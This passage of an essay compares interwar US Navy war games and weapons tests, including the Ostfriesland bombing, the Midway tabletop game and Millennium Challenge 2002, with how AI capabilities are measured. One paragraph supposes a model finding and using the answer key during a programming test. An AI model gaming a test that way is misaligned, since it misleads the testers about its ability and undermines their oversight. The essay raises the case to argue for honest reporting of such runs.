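| Night surface fighting | Safety limits, and a wrong assumption about Japanese torpedoes | Partly. The lack of practice was visible, but the range of the Type 93 was secret |
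| Flight-deck cruiser | Assumption that the ship would work as designed | Only partly, without building one |
| Rigid airships | Assumption that they could survive the weather | Yes, at least after the loss of *Shenandoah* |
| High-level bombing | Assumed hit rate | Yes, from tests on moving ships in the 1920s |
| Flying boats as bombers | Assumed losses | Partly. Mock interceptions could show that fighters would catch them, but not how many they would shoot down |

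The torpedo was both a false alarm and a missed capability. The 1926 test made the exploder look more capable than it was, and the Navy did not foresee that its submarines could do great damage once they had torpedoes that worked.

Withers's reforms in 1941 show how much the Navy could learn without live weapons. He suspended the peacetime rules for target practice, ordered regular deep dives and had destroyers hunt his submarines. The dives exposed weak pipes and fittings, which crews repaired. He also sent submarines on long practice patrols and found that they could not make enough fresh water to stay out more than a month. The Navy designed and installed new equipment just as the war began.

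He also had his crews fire many more torpedoes, under conditions as close to war as he could make them. This helped them learn to aim, but it did not reveal that the exploders were defective, because the practice torpedoes still carried no explosives.

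## How have military tests been bent to protect or promote a view?

The Navy came to trust its torpedo exploder after the 1926 test without anyone cheating. In other cases, people who wanted a particular answer shaped a test's conditions, its scoring or the account that reached the public. One famous dispute began in 1920, when the Navy set off explosives on its old battleship *Indiana*.

Brigadier General William "Billy" Mitchell, the assistant chief of the Army Air Service, wanted an independent air force that would take over naval aviation, as the Royal Air Force had done in Britain in 1918. He told Congress that aircraft could sink any battleship. Navy leaders therefore had to defend both their battleships and their own air arm. *A Fundamental Weapon* (Horwood and Price, 2021) shows that some of Mitchell's naval opponents believed in air power. Admiral Sims, the president of the War College,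 told a House committee in February 1921 that he would rather put money into carriers and aircraft, but he wanted naval officers to control them.

### A reassuring report on *Indiana*

In the autumn of 1920, Navy crews exploded charges on *Indiana*'s deck and underwater at measured distances from her hull. Separately, aircraft dropped only dummy bombs on her, to find out what share would hit. Setting off charges in chosen positions was a sensible way to study damage, because engineers could control where each explosion happened and record the pressure on the hull.

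The trouble came in January 1921, when the Navy released to the public a report on the tests by Captain William Leahy, its director of gunnery exercises. Newspaper stories such as *Can't Destroy Warship with Aerial Bombs* quoted his view that the tests pointed to the "improbability" of bombs destroying a modern battleship or putting it completely out of action. But the longer extract in the New York Herald shows that Leahy had also considered the probable effect of anti-aircraft fire on planes that had to fly low to hit a moving ship. His conclusion rested heavily on an assumption that the tests had not examined, because *Indiana* had not been moving and had not fired at any planes.

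Readers had already seen very different evidence. Correll (2008) writes in *Billy Mitchell and the Battleships* that a London magazine published two photographs on December 11, 1920, showing massive damage to *Indiana*, and that the New York Tribune then printed seven more. When Mitchell cited the tests before Congress, the Navy complained that it had given the Army the data in confidence.

Army observers watched a 1,850-pound bomb explode between *Indiana*'s two smokestacks. It demolished the structure around them and cracked the armor beneath a gun turret. The observers concluded that the same bomb would put a modern battleship out of action, although they could not tell whether the blast would reach the engines below the armored deck. Naval officers replied that *Indiana* was old, thinly armored and at anchor, and that men had placed the bomb on her deck. Mitchell's supporters answered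 that a bomb falling from a great height would do more damage, because it would pierce the deck before exploding. Both sides had a point, because placing a bomb by hand guarantees a hit but removes the speed that might carry it through armor.

Later writers have accused the Navy of falsifying the score. Correll says the Navy credited the bombers with 11 percent accuracy when further evidence pointed to about 40 percent. A U.S. Naval Institute article calls the test "rigged" and says that, by some accounts, the Navy counted only about a quarter of the real hits. According to the article's footnote, that fraction is 11 divided by 40, rounded down.

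A page in the Herald suggests a more innocent explanation, that a later writer may have mistaken a figure for guns for one about bombs. The page lists 11.2 percent as the accuracy of a battleship's guns at 15,000 yards. A diagram on the same page shows 251 bombs dropped from 6,000 feet, of which 55 (22 percent) hit the ship. Another 50 landed close enough to endanger it, which brings the total to 42 percent.

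Horwood and Price reject the accusation that the Navy planned to deceive. They describe its full report as long and meticulous, and say the accuracy of the dummy bombs impressed naval officers. They also point out that the explosive charges on *Indiana* were heavier than any bomb a carrier plane could then deliver. On this evidence, the test was honest, but the Navy kept much of it private and released a conclusion that favored its own side.

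### Mitchell and *Ostfriesland*

Under pressure from Congress, the Navy invited the Army to help bomb several captured German warships, including the battleship *Ostfriesland*. Minutes of a May 10, 1921 planning conference, included in the Navy Department Library's *The Naval Bombing Experiments*, show that the two sides wanted different tests. The Navy wanted to start with small bombs, stop after each attack and inspect the damage. Mitchell, of the Army, said that once his men got going, they would want to "follow up our attacks and push it." Captain Watts of the Navy answered that this was fine for destroying a ship, "but we want to determine the effect."

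Mitchell accepted the Navy's terms, which allowed the Army at least two hits with its heaviest bombs. He also asked whether a bomb that exploded in the water beside the ship would count as a hit. Captain Kurtz replied that a board of observers would decide, though he thought an inspection should follow. This question turned out to be crucial, but the conference did not discuss it further.

On July 20, Navy and Army planes dropped 52 bombs of up to 600 pounds on *Ostfriesland* and hit her 13 times, according to *The Naval Bombing Experiments* (Johnson, 1921). Captain Alfred Johnson directed the air operations for the Navy. Inspectors found little damage from the direct hits, but near misses had opened leaks below the waterline. *Wotan's Workshop* (McCue, 2005) adds that only two of the nine lightest bombs that struck her exploded. Some of her apparent toughness came from defective bombs. Water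 kept entering overnight, with no crew aboard to pump it out. After three hits from 1,000-pound bombs the next morning, her stern was five feet lower in the water.

Correll, whose account favors Mitchell, says that Johnson then told the Army to bring no more than three of its 2,000-pound bombs. Mitchell sent every plane he had ready and replied that they would keep attacking until they had scored their two hits. But he had ordered the crews to aim for the water beside the ship, where an explosion would do more harm to the hull. If near misses did not count, the crews could keep bombing without reaching the two-hit limit. They dropped seven bombs, none of which hit, and *Ostfriesland* sank 22 minutes after the first one fell.

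The sinking also destroyed the evidence the Navy wanted. Inspectors never saw what a 2,000-pound bomb had done to the hull, and without a direct hit they could not learn what one would do to a crew or a ship's communications. Mitchell believed the Navy had tried to stop him from sinking the ship, partly by anchoring her about 70 miles from his airfield. *The Naval Bombing Experiments Off the Virginia Capes*, Johnson's 1959 retrospective, gives the Navy's reasons for choosing the site. They include open water clear of shipping lanes, shallow enough for the targets to anchor but deep enough that their wrecks would not endanger other ships.

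The observers listed how the tests had differed from war. Most of the targets were at anchor, with no crews to control damage, no guns firing and no fighters protecting them. The weather was good, the planes flew low, and a line of destroyers showed them the way. The observers still concluded that the airplane was a powerful weapon, because every ship the planes attacked with live bombs had sunk. Mitchell kept his planes out of the test against the moving target, the old battleship *Iowa*, because he considered it meaningless without live bombs.

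By McCue's definition, an experiment needs a question, more than one possible outcome, and advance agreement on what each outcome would mean. The sinking settled little because the Navy and Mitchell never agreed on the question. Afterwards, Mitchell declared battleships obsolete, while a joint board of senior Army and Navy officers called the battleship "still the backbone of the fleet." According to *Bombs and Battleships*, a newspaper report of the time, naval men said the tests had proved only what everybody already knew.

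No one could now dispute that bombs alone could sink an anchored, undefended battleship, but whether they could sink one that was moving and firing back remained open. Leahy had assumed that a battleship's guns would keep bombers away, and Mitchell had assumed that they would not, but neither man's test included guns firing at planes.

### The dice before Midway

Between May 1 and 4, 1942, Japanese commanders rehearsed their attack on Midway in a tabletop game aboard the battleship *Yamato*. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki ran the game and was its chief umpire. He was also chief of staff to Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the fleet's commander, so he was judging his own headquarters' plan.

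The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) gives the best-known version of what happened. The officer playing the Americans sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and awarded nine hits, enough to sink *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the number to three, which kept *Akagi* afloat. *Kaga* was still ruled sunk, but it reappeared in a later game about attacks on New Caledonia and Fiji. A month later, American planes destroyed both ships in the real Battle of Midway.

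The story comes from Mitsuo Fuchida, who commanded *Akagi*'s air group and described the game in a 1951 book. Rob Doane, the museum's curator, writes that no other account confirms the reversal and that no records of the game survived the war. Fuchida is an unreliable witness. He claimed that the Japanese carriers at Midway were minutes from launching a strike when American dive bombers arrived, but records show that the planes were still in their hangars. Many American historians relied on his book for decades, according to HistoryNet's review of Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully's *Shattered Sword* (2005).

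Retelling has also changed the story. Cox (2017), in *Battle of Midway*, writes that the American player did exactly what Admiral Nimitz later did, that the umpire ruled his moves "impossible", and that the Japanese then restored their losses. Cox, who directed the Navy's history command, gives no source for this. His version makes the game look like an accurate forecast. In the museum's version, the game was wrong about the weapon, because its bombers came from Midway, while dive bombers from American ships destroyed the real carriers.

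If Ugaki did reduce the hits, he was probably right about the bombers. By Cox's count, B-17s dropped more than 320 bombs on the Japanese fleet at Midway, and all of them missed. If each bomb had even a 1 percent chance of hitting, the chance of 320 misses would be only about one in 25.

After lowering the hits, Ugaki could still have asked what would happen if dive bombers arrived instead. American planes had reached the carriers, and a better weapon might do what those bombers could not. Fuchida's broader complaint is more damaging than the story of the dice. He wrote that Ugaki frequently set aside umpires' rulings, and that every operation then went off without the slightest difficulty. A series of reversals that always help the plan suggests that the umpire is protecting it, even if a single reversal may only correct a freak result. Parshall and Tully, who corrected many of Fuchida's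 errors, also called the game "four days of scripted silliness."

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known modern dispute of this kind concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, an American exercise that combined computer simulation with real troops. It cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, a fictional enemy in the Persian Gulf. Expecting Blue, the American side, to attack, he struck first with a mass of missiles and small boats. He sent orders by means Blue could not intercept, such as motorcycle courier. Most accounts say the simulation counted 16 American warships as sunk, including an aircraft carrier.

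The controllers restored the ships and continued. The organizers argued that the exercise had other aims. It was meant to test new ways of commanding a joint force, and thousands of troops were waiting to practice landings that could not go ahead if Blue had already lost. Ending a three-week exercise after a few days would have wasted most of the money and preparation.

This justifies restoring the fleet, but not everything the controllers did next. They told Red to switch on air-defense radars where Blue could find and destroy them, and stopped it from firing at some of the aircraft carrying Blue's troops. Van Riper stepped down as Red's commander in protest. Before the exercise, the general in charge had said that play would be free and that Red could win. The organizers' final report acknowledged that they had constrained Red so much that the outcome was scripted. Blue's eventual victory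 was therefore no evidence that its new methods worked. If the controllers needed a successful landing, they could have announced it as a rehearsal.

### When is a reset legitimate?

A long exercise sometimes needs a reset, in which controllers reverse a ruling or bring back lost forces so that play can continue. A reset becomes concealment when the lessons people draw from the exercise omit the original result. To distinguish the two, one can check whether someone recorded the first ruling, whether it reached the people who would act on those lessons, and whether anyone analyzed what led to it.

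The reprieve that umpires gave *Lexington* in 1929 passes these checks, because the reason was recorded and the fleet's commander discussed the danger to carriers in his report. The Midway game cannot pass the first check because no record survives. That does not prove concealment, but historians have only one doubtful witness to rely on. The result for Millennium Challenge is mixed, since the organizers' final report covered the sinking of the fleet, but the public learned of the dispute mainly because Van Riper complained.

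AI testers also need resets. Suppose a model finds the answer key on the first day of a week-long programming test. The testers have to remove the key and start again, because they can learn little about the model's programming ability from the first run. But that run shows that the model can find and use a weakness in the test, which may matter more than its eventual score. An honest report would describe both runs and explain why the testers stopped the first.

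### Exercises that nobody could fail

The checks for a reset can only work if an exercise can produce an unwelcome result. McCue calls an event with only one possible outcome a demonstration, and the Navy had come to rely on something similar to certify that its ships were ready for war. In 2016 Admiral Scott Swift, the commander of the Pacific Fleet, revived the Fleet Problems, with a specialized Red team playing the enemy. In Filipoff's *The Navy's New Fleet Problem Experiments and Stunning Revelations of Military Failure*, Swift describes crews who had practiced their tasks separately but "never practiced them together" against an informed enemy free to choose his moves.

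In one of his examples, officers routinely used a tactic in exercises and assumed the fleet could carry it out. When ships tried it at sea under free play, officers discovered that the fleet had never performed it. The earlier exercises had given the tactic no chance to fail, so nobody had to hide a failure.

Some officers objected to adding free play because they feared it would take time away from certification and thought it unfair to give the hardest tasks to crews who had not yet qualified. Their objection makes sense if the purpose is to teach basic skills, since a beginner who loses at once may learn very little. But a certificate earned without free play shows only that a crew can follow a procedure. Swift found that some standard procedures could put a whole carrier group at risk because the people who wrote them had not considered a war against a strong navy. He also expected that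 crews facing a realistic problem would probably fail, though crews seldom failed in regular training.

Filipoff, who strongly favors free play, thinks even the new Fleet Problems were too cautious in one respect, because Swift let crews use only weapons the fleet already had. This rule avoided the false confidence that imaginary weapons can create, but it also ruled out a method that had helped the interwar Navy, whose officers began practicing with imaginary large carriers years before they had real ones.

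## Did the exercises change the Navy?

When Japan attacked in December 1941, the United States Navy had seven carriers by Jones's count, crews who could land planes quickly and park them on deck, and a war plan rewritten partly because of a Newport game. But it was still investing heavily in battleships. The Two-Ocean Navy Act of July 1940 authorized 385,000 tons of new battleships and 200,000 tons of new carriers. A new battleship weighed about twice as much as a new carrier, so the tonnage was enough for roughly seven of each.

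The Navy kept its battleships as a hedge. In the early 1920s the General Board, a panel of senior officers who advised the Secretary of the Navy, warned against relying on "mere theories as to the future development of new and untried weapons". Jan van Tol explains in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (1997) that the Navy never had the money to buy enough carriers to show that battleships were obsolete. Without that evidence, giving up battleships would have been risky. According to Military Strategy Magazine, the Navy ended its battleship program only after Midway, when it canceled the planned *Montana* class.

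The Navy made progress with carriers in peacetime but stopped short of relying on them. Scholars disagree about how much the exercises had to do with either outcome.

### Pressure from outside

The political scientist Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that armed services usually resist major change until civilian leaders, afraid of losing a war, force it on them. The civilians get help from officers with unconventional ideas, whom he called mavericks. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Military Innovation* (2005) illustrate his theory with Britain's air defense system. Griffin (2017) notes in *Military Innovation Studies* that Posen's cases were Britain, France and Germany between the wars, so American carriers are a fair test of how far the theory extends.

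Van Tol thinks outside pressure pushed the Navy to try out its ideas at sea by the mid-1920s. Billy Mitchell's campaign for a separate air force alarmed the Navy, because Britain had already moved its naval aircraft into the Royal Air Force. Horwood and Price write that Congress at one point seemed likely to force new carriers on the Navy. In 1925 the Office of Naval Intelligence prepared material describing the Royal Air Force as "a service of no traditions and no accomplishments" for officers to use with newspaper editors and Rotary clubs.

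But some naval officers supported carriers without outside pressure. Between 1915 and 1917, Lieutenant Commander Henry Mustin was already describing carrier planes as a force that could strike ships and targets on land. In 1921, Admiral Sims told a House committee that the Navy should convert six unfinished battleships into carriers. Civilians were often more reluctant. Kuehn (2023) writes in *Lying to Ourselves* that they were slow to pay for carriers, or any other ships, between 1922 and 1933. Mitchell's campaign helped the carriers largely because it failed, since he wanted to take the Navy's aircraft away.

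Diplomats trying to limit battleships did more for the carrier than any other civilians. Van Tol points out that without the Washington treaty, the Navy would have finished *Lexington* and *Saratoga* as battlecruisers instead of carriers. In late 1917 the British had sent the Americans the design of Britain's first purpose-built carrier, which was much smaller than those two ships, and he sees little reason to think that American designers would have departed far from it.

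The Navy could still have built the wrong ships. *Lexington* and *Saratoga* used up about 66,000 of the 135,000 tons the treaty allowed for carriers. In 1927 a Navy board recommended building five small carriers of the *Ranger* design, which would have been just under 14,000 tons each if the remaining 69,000 tons were split evenly. The plan fit Newport's finding that a fleet needed many flight decks, but *Ranger* proved unsatisfactory. The Navy built only one and then turned to larger ships.

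### Careers for pilots

Stephen Rosen argues in *Winning the Next War* (1994) that armed services can prepare for a new kind of war without civilians forcing them to, and American carriers are one of his main cases. In his account, respected senior officers first develop a "new theory of victory", an explanation of how their service will win a future war. They work out what new tasks this will involve, partly by simulating them. Then they create a path to promotion for younger officers who are good at those tasks. According to course notes on the book, Rosen thinks that new machines create possibilities and organizations decide which ones to develop, so technology alone does not determine the outcome.

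Rear Admiral William Moffett fits this description well. He ran the Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 until 1933, when he died in the crash of the airship *Akron*. Van Tol credits him with protecting innovators such as Reeves and influencing the promotion of junior officers. Such a policy takes a long time to show results. An officer who learned to fly at 30 in 1922 would be 50 in 1942, about the right age to command a carrier.

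In 1926 (1925 according to Van Tol), Congress required the captains of carriers, seaplane tenders and naval air stations to be aviators. The law supports Rosen, because it meant pilots could expect to command. But Congress passed it soon after Mitchell's court-martial, when the future of military aviation was a national controversy, so it also supports Posen. Moffett had built influence in Congress and urged prominent people to speak to the President. Because he was an admiral who got what he wanted with the help of civilians, it is hard to say which theory the law supports more.

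Rosen's theory fits the last years of peace less well. By 1941 pilots had a career path, but most senior officers had not adopted a theory of victory built around carriers. Jones writes that they still considered carriers useful for scouting, raiding and air cover, but too vulnerable for the main battle. Rosen could reply that such changes take a generation and that the war came before this one was complete.

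The scholars also disagree about money. According to a reviewer of Rosen's book, Rosen found that innovation is no harder when budgets are tight. James Russell (2020), in *Twenty-First-Century Innovation Pathways for the U.S. Navy*, finds that money from Congress fueled every major cycle of American naval innovation since the 1880s. Both findings can be true of carriers. Students at Newport could use imaginary carriers in war games for almost nothing, but only Congress could pay for the fleet that the Navy began building in 1940, which Kuehn describes as several times the size of Japan's.

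### Officers who had to convince one another

*Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011) pays more attention to how officers argued about aviation than to who led the change. It names the Bureau of Aeronautics, the War College and the General Board as three of the four "players" critical to innovation in naval aviation before the war. The fourth was presumably the fleet.

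Van Tol, who based his article on their earlier research, shows that other bodies also took part in the exchange between Newport and the fleet. The Bureau gave Newport data on aircraft for its rules, and lessons from the games and exercises went into the design of new ships. The General Board reviewed those designs in secret hearings, where senior officers and technical experts argued over the evidence. But Price (1989), in *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*, emphasizes that the Board could only advise, so it had to persuade the Secretary. An enthusiast in one of these bodies therefore had to convince people in the others, who had different jobs and information.

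The Navy developed its torpedoes in the same years, which makes them a useful comparison. The Bureau of Ordnance built the magnetic exploder, judged its own tests and ruled on the submariners' complaints. The Bureau of Aeronautics, by contrast, bought most of its planes from private companies that competed to design them, and pilots then flew the planes in front of the whole fleet.

This supports Hone and colleagues, but aviation and torpedoes differed in more than outside scrutiny. Pilots tested their planes every day by flying them, but submariners never found out in peacetime whether their torpedoes would explode. Even a Bureau of Ordnance that welcomed criticism would have needed to pay for live shots to find out.

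Trent Hone, a different historian from Thomas, traces the Navy's habit of testing ideas to well before the Fleet Problems. In a lecture at the Pritzker Military Museum and Library, he described the Navy as a learning system whose rules focused officers' efforts but left them room to experiment. In 1913 Charles Badger, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, had officers explore ideas on a game board and then test them at sea. Sims used the same method with the fleet's torpedo flotilla to develop a shared doctrine, so that captains could cooperate in battle without constant orders. The officers he brought with him included William Pratt, who in 1929 let Reeves take *Saratoga* on her run toward the Panama Canal.

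If Trent Hone is right, the Fleet Problems were as much a result of the Navy's willingness to learn as a cause of it. But a good learning system can still miss things. Even in surface warfare, the subject of Hone's book, American ships fought badly at night off Guadalcanal in 1942, though they improved quickly. During that campaign, an officer on a destroyer developed a combat information center, where the crew could combine reports from radar and lookouts. Hone and colleagues write that veterans were soon teaching the method in schools near the combat zone.

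### How Newport gained and lost influence

The College had used war games to win support long before it used them to study carriers. In the early 1890s it was short of money, and many officers thought they should learn about war aboard a ship. The College's president, Henry Taylor, sent reports on the games to the Navy, talked to journalists and invited the Secretary of the Navy to watch. An essay for the Hoover Institution quotes the Secretary as "well pleased" after his visit in 1895.

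After the First World War, the College's position was stronger but still awkward. Sims had testified before Congress against the Secretary of the Navy, and according to the same essay, traditional officers often dismissed the games. In 1934, a year after the game that helped change the plan for a Pacific war, the Navy moved the College out of the Office of the Chief of Naval Operations and into its education system.

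Friedman, in his article for the Hoover Institution, finds it odd that this followed such a success. The Navy also stopped asking for the College's views on the design of new warships. This suggests that the Navy's leaders did not value the College as highly as later historians have. But the War Plans Division still took only the College's graduates and received reports on the games.

The College may have had more influence through its students than through its reports. Both sides had aircraft in game after game, so officers who did not fly had to learn what planes could do. Raymond Spruance, a cruiser specialist, later commanded two of the American carriers at Midway. William Halsey came to Newport as a destroyer specialist and, according to Friedman, left wanting aviation training. This influence is harder to prove than a change in a war plan, because an officer may not remember where he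 first came across an idea. Halsey also had other reasons to learn to fly once the law reserved carriers for aviators.

*Transformation and Innovation* goes much further, claiming that the games led to "the creation of carrier doctrine" before the Navy had an operational carrier. That is fair if doctrine means a few principles, such as striking the enemy's carriers first, but wrong if it means knowing how to use several carriers together. Van Tol found no record of Newport working on that problem in the 1930s. This puzzles him, because Reeves commanded the United States Fleet in the mid-1930s and could presumably have had someone study it.

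During the war, the Pacific Fleet took over solving tactical problems from the Naval War College in Newport. The fleet's officers had fresh evidence from battle, which the College lacked. Hone and colleagues write that the College never regained its old role.

### What the Navy learned in combat

The historian Craig Felker argues that the exercises made the Navy's doctrine less rigid than people usually suppose. The disputes of the 1930s partly support him, since officers who still expected a great fleet battle argued openly over whether carriers should operate apart from the battleships. But they were arguing about how to win that battle, and few asked whether something else would decide the war.

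Jones accepts that the exercises revealed what carriers might do, but he thinks the Navy learned its decisive lessons in combat. At Midway, American dive-bomber squadrons coordinated poorly and had limited fighter protection. In the Guadalcanal campaign later that year, carriers operated alone or in loose pairs, without standard formations or reliable ways to direct fighters. The Navy lost *Wasp* and *Hornet*. Osborne Hardison, who had commanded *Enterprise* in the Battle of Santa Cruz that October, wrote that "what is urgently needed is a sound doctrine."

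Officers began proposing solutions before the end of 1942. Rear Admiral Frederick Sherman wanted several carriers to sail in one tight formation and coordinate when they launched and landed planes. Jones writes that the Navy still had no definitive guidance on either subject in the spring of 1943. The Pacific Fleet issued new doctrine in mid-1943. By early 1944, its fast carriers worked in groups, shared radar information, and could keep planes over a target continuously instead of sending one large wave.

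This is strong evidence that the exercises had left a major problem unsolved. Part of the reason was a shortage of carriers. The Navy had only five first-line carriers in 1939, and two for much of the interwar period, so it could not easily practice with a group of four. But the College had been using imaginary ships in its war games since 1923, so the shortage does not explain why nobody seems to have studied the problem there.

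The Navy learned from combat how to use a carrier fleet, but its officers had done much of the work of creating one in peacetime. Van Tol notes that lessons from *Langley*, *Lexington* and *Saratoga* went directly into the design of the *Essex* class, the large carriers that joined the fleet from 1943. The Navy also did some preparation for air defense before Pearl Harbor. During exercises in summer 1941, Halsey and his staff confirmed the value of a British method for using radar to direct fighters.

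Wartime learning was also slower and less organized than it can seem in hindsight. Jones finds that it depended at first on individuals such as Nimitz and Sherman. Official bulletins on the battles of August to October 1942 did not appear until March 1943. The new doctrine arrived along with better radar, better radios and many more carriers, so it is difficult to say how much of the improvement came from experience. According to the reviewer of Rosen's book, Rosen thinks innovation is easier in peacetime than in war, when confusion hides what is working. The carrier record suggests that this depends on the problem, since training a generation of pilots takes decades, but a fleet that already has pilots and ships can rewrite its instructions in months.

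### What Britain and Japan learned

Britain finished the First World War with the world's leading carrier force. But in 1918 it had put all its military aircraft under the new Royal Air Force, and many of the naval officers who had tried using carriers to attack transferred to the new service, which believed in bombing enemy cities and industry. The officers who stayed in the navy mostly thought of aircraft as a way to find the enemy fleet and help battleships hit it. The Royal Navy did not regain full control of its carrier aircraft until 1939.

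The British also drew their lessons from poor equipment. They had built four carriers before anyone understood what sustained flying at sea required, and could not afford to replace them. The ships' small capacity limited the design of their planes, which in turn limited what officers could try. In van Tol's words, the navy was "learning the wrong lessons from the wrong ships". The Royal Air Force opposed putting more planes on each carrier because the navy's planes and the RAF's bombers came out of the same budget. Friedman notes that students at Britain's naval staff college in the 1930s heard one lecture on naval aviation and played one game.

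Britain is a difficult case for Posen. Civilian leaders there backed an air defense system that worked very well in 1940, but civilian leaders had also created the separate air force that held back the carriers. Outside pressure can force a service to change, but the change may not be an improvement.

But the British also did some things well. In November 1940 a small force of British carrier planes disabled three Italian battleships in harbor at Taranto. The Royal Navy gave its newer carriers armored flight decks because it expected to fight in the Mediterranean, within reach of enemy airfields. The British had been directing fighters by radar in battle, and the Americans learned how to do it from them.

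Japan's navy is even harder to fit into an account that credits American exercises. It built every ton of carriers the treaties allowed. Jones writes that it entered the war with better carrier planes, more experienced pilots and refined doctrine. It had also learned to operate six carriers together, which the American Navy had not. Japanese admirals answered to civilians much less than American admirals did, so civilian intervention was not necessary for building a good carrier force.

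The Japanese failed to learn how to sustain such a force. Kuehn argues that their plan for one decisive battle, modeled on their victory over Russia in 1905, had become dogma. They trained a small number of superb pilots and designed planes with long range and little protection. That made sense for a short war, but once the pilots began to die, Japan could not replace them quickly enough.

Japan had more recent combat experience than either of the other two navies, because it had used its carriers almost constantly around China since 1932. But that experience did not lead Japan to correct its plan, and Kuehn points out that it made the veteran pilots even harder to replace. China could not sink Japanese carriers or kill their crews at the rate the United States later would. Navies can learn things from combat that exercises miss, as Jones argues, but what they learn depends on the opponent.

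### One success, seen in hindsight

Historians have studied the American Navy's carriers closely because the carriers won. Scholars of military innovation also tend to count a change as an innovation only if it made a force fight better. Many of these successes involved exercises, open argument and far-sighted admirals. To know whether these caused the success, one would also have to look at navies that had them and failed.

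Comparing the three navies helps only a little. Britain differed from the United States in who controlled the planes, how large the carriers were, how officers trained, how much money it had and where it expected to fight. Because there are more differences than navies, a historian can pick almost any of them as the cause. Griffin warns scholars in this field against rushing to adopt theories that merely seem to fit, and several theories fit the case of carriers.

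Hindsight also makes the exercises look more prophetic than they were. In a lecture at Newport in 1960, Nimitz said that officers had played out the war with Japan there so often, and in so many variations, that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". This cannot be strictly true, since Nimitz had to order his submarines to switch off a torpedo exploder that nobody at Newport had doubted. The deeper problem is that officers who play out enough possibilities will probably get some right by chance. If they raised 100 independent possibilities, each with a 5 percent chance of coming true, five would come true on average, and the chance that none did would be less than 1 percent (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). Playing out an event in advance is valuable practice, but it counts as a forecast only if the players had some reason to take that event more seriously than the other 99.

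A few links between exercises and decisions are strong enough to hold despite these doubts. Historians can trace the new war plan to the 1933 game, for example, and the Navy's decision to keep parking planes on deck to the trials aboard *Langley*. It is much harder to show that 17 years of Fleet Problems made the Navy as a whole readier for a carrier war, because nobody can observe how it would have developed without them.

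The Navy's submarines are the closest thing to a control group for its carriers. They sailed in the same Fleet Problems, under many of the same admirals. Their officers could speak in the same critiques, and the lesson they took from the exercises was to hide.

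## What does a sudden gain in AI capability look like in the data?

In 1929 it was hard to say whether *Lexington* and *Saratoga* broke a trend, because the Navy had only one earlier carrier to compare them with. AI testers have far more data. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes scores for more than 150 models released since early 2023. But whether a new score counts as a jump still depends on which earlier models are included in the trend and which units are used to measure capability.

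METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports each model's "time horizon". A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the software tasks that take a person an hour. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A tenfold rise in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than a tenfold rise from 30 minutes to five hours.

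The trend in time horizons is also more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times. It found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. One surprising horizon is therefore weak evidence of a sudden gain in capability.

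Scores can break from a trend by stepping up once and then rising at the old rate, or by starting to rise faster. After a single step of six points, models stay six points above the old trend, but after a change of rate the gap keeps growing. With only one or two models since the break, nobody can tell which has happened.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

The best-known dispute about sudden gains began in 2022 and concerned models of different sizes, not models released one after another. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it, larger ones had it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, for example, scores on simple arithmetic stayed near zero until the models had about 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts),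 and then rose sharply.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) rescored answers from one family of models. When an answer had to match exactly, arithmetic ability seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. When nearly right answers also earned credit, it improved smoothly with size. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the apparently emergent abilities showed up under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

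Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of completing the task is *p*²⁰:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 1.2 percent |
| 85 percent | 3.9 percent |
| 90 percent | 12.2 percent |
| 95 percent | 35.8 percent |
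| 99 percent | 81.8 percent |

Raising the accuracy of each step from 80 to 95 percent raises success on the whole task from about 1.2 percent to 36 percent. A small test makes the change look even more abrupt. A model with a 1.2 percent success rate has a 56 percent chance of failing all 50 tasks in a test, so testers could easily conclude that it had no ability.

The rate of completed tasks, which rises abruptly, may still be the figure that matters in use. Someone who asks a model for a working program gets little from 19 correct steps out of 20. Similarly, an American torpedo in 1942 had to run at the right depth and then explode, so a well-aimed shot could still fail to sink a ship. Accuracy on each step, which rises smoothly, is more useful for warning. A tester who saw it rise from 80 to 85 percent could work out how often the model would complete whole tasks at 95 percent, even though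 it still failed almost all of them.

That warning depends on knowing which steps to score, and people often learn this only after a model has succeeded. The calculation also assumes that the model never corrects itself. If it became able to detect and fix half its mistakes, its effective accuracy on each step would rise from 80 to 90 percent, and its success on the whole task from 1 to 12 percent. A tester who scored only its first attempt at each step would see no improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a scoring rule can make progress look like a jump, but they did not show that every jump has this cause.

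### Epoch AI's index in November 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index merges scores from many tests into one scale. To find the trend, Epoch AI fits a straight line through the scores of models that ranked highest when they came out. The line rose 6 points a year for the older models. Since September 2024, it has risen 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

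On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. According to *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, it scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to data from September 1, reached 168.0 on November 12, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. The new model was therefore about six points above the trend, or roughly five months ahead of it, and just inside the top of the interval.

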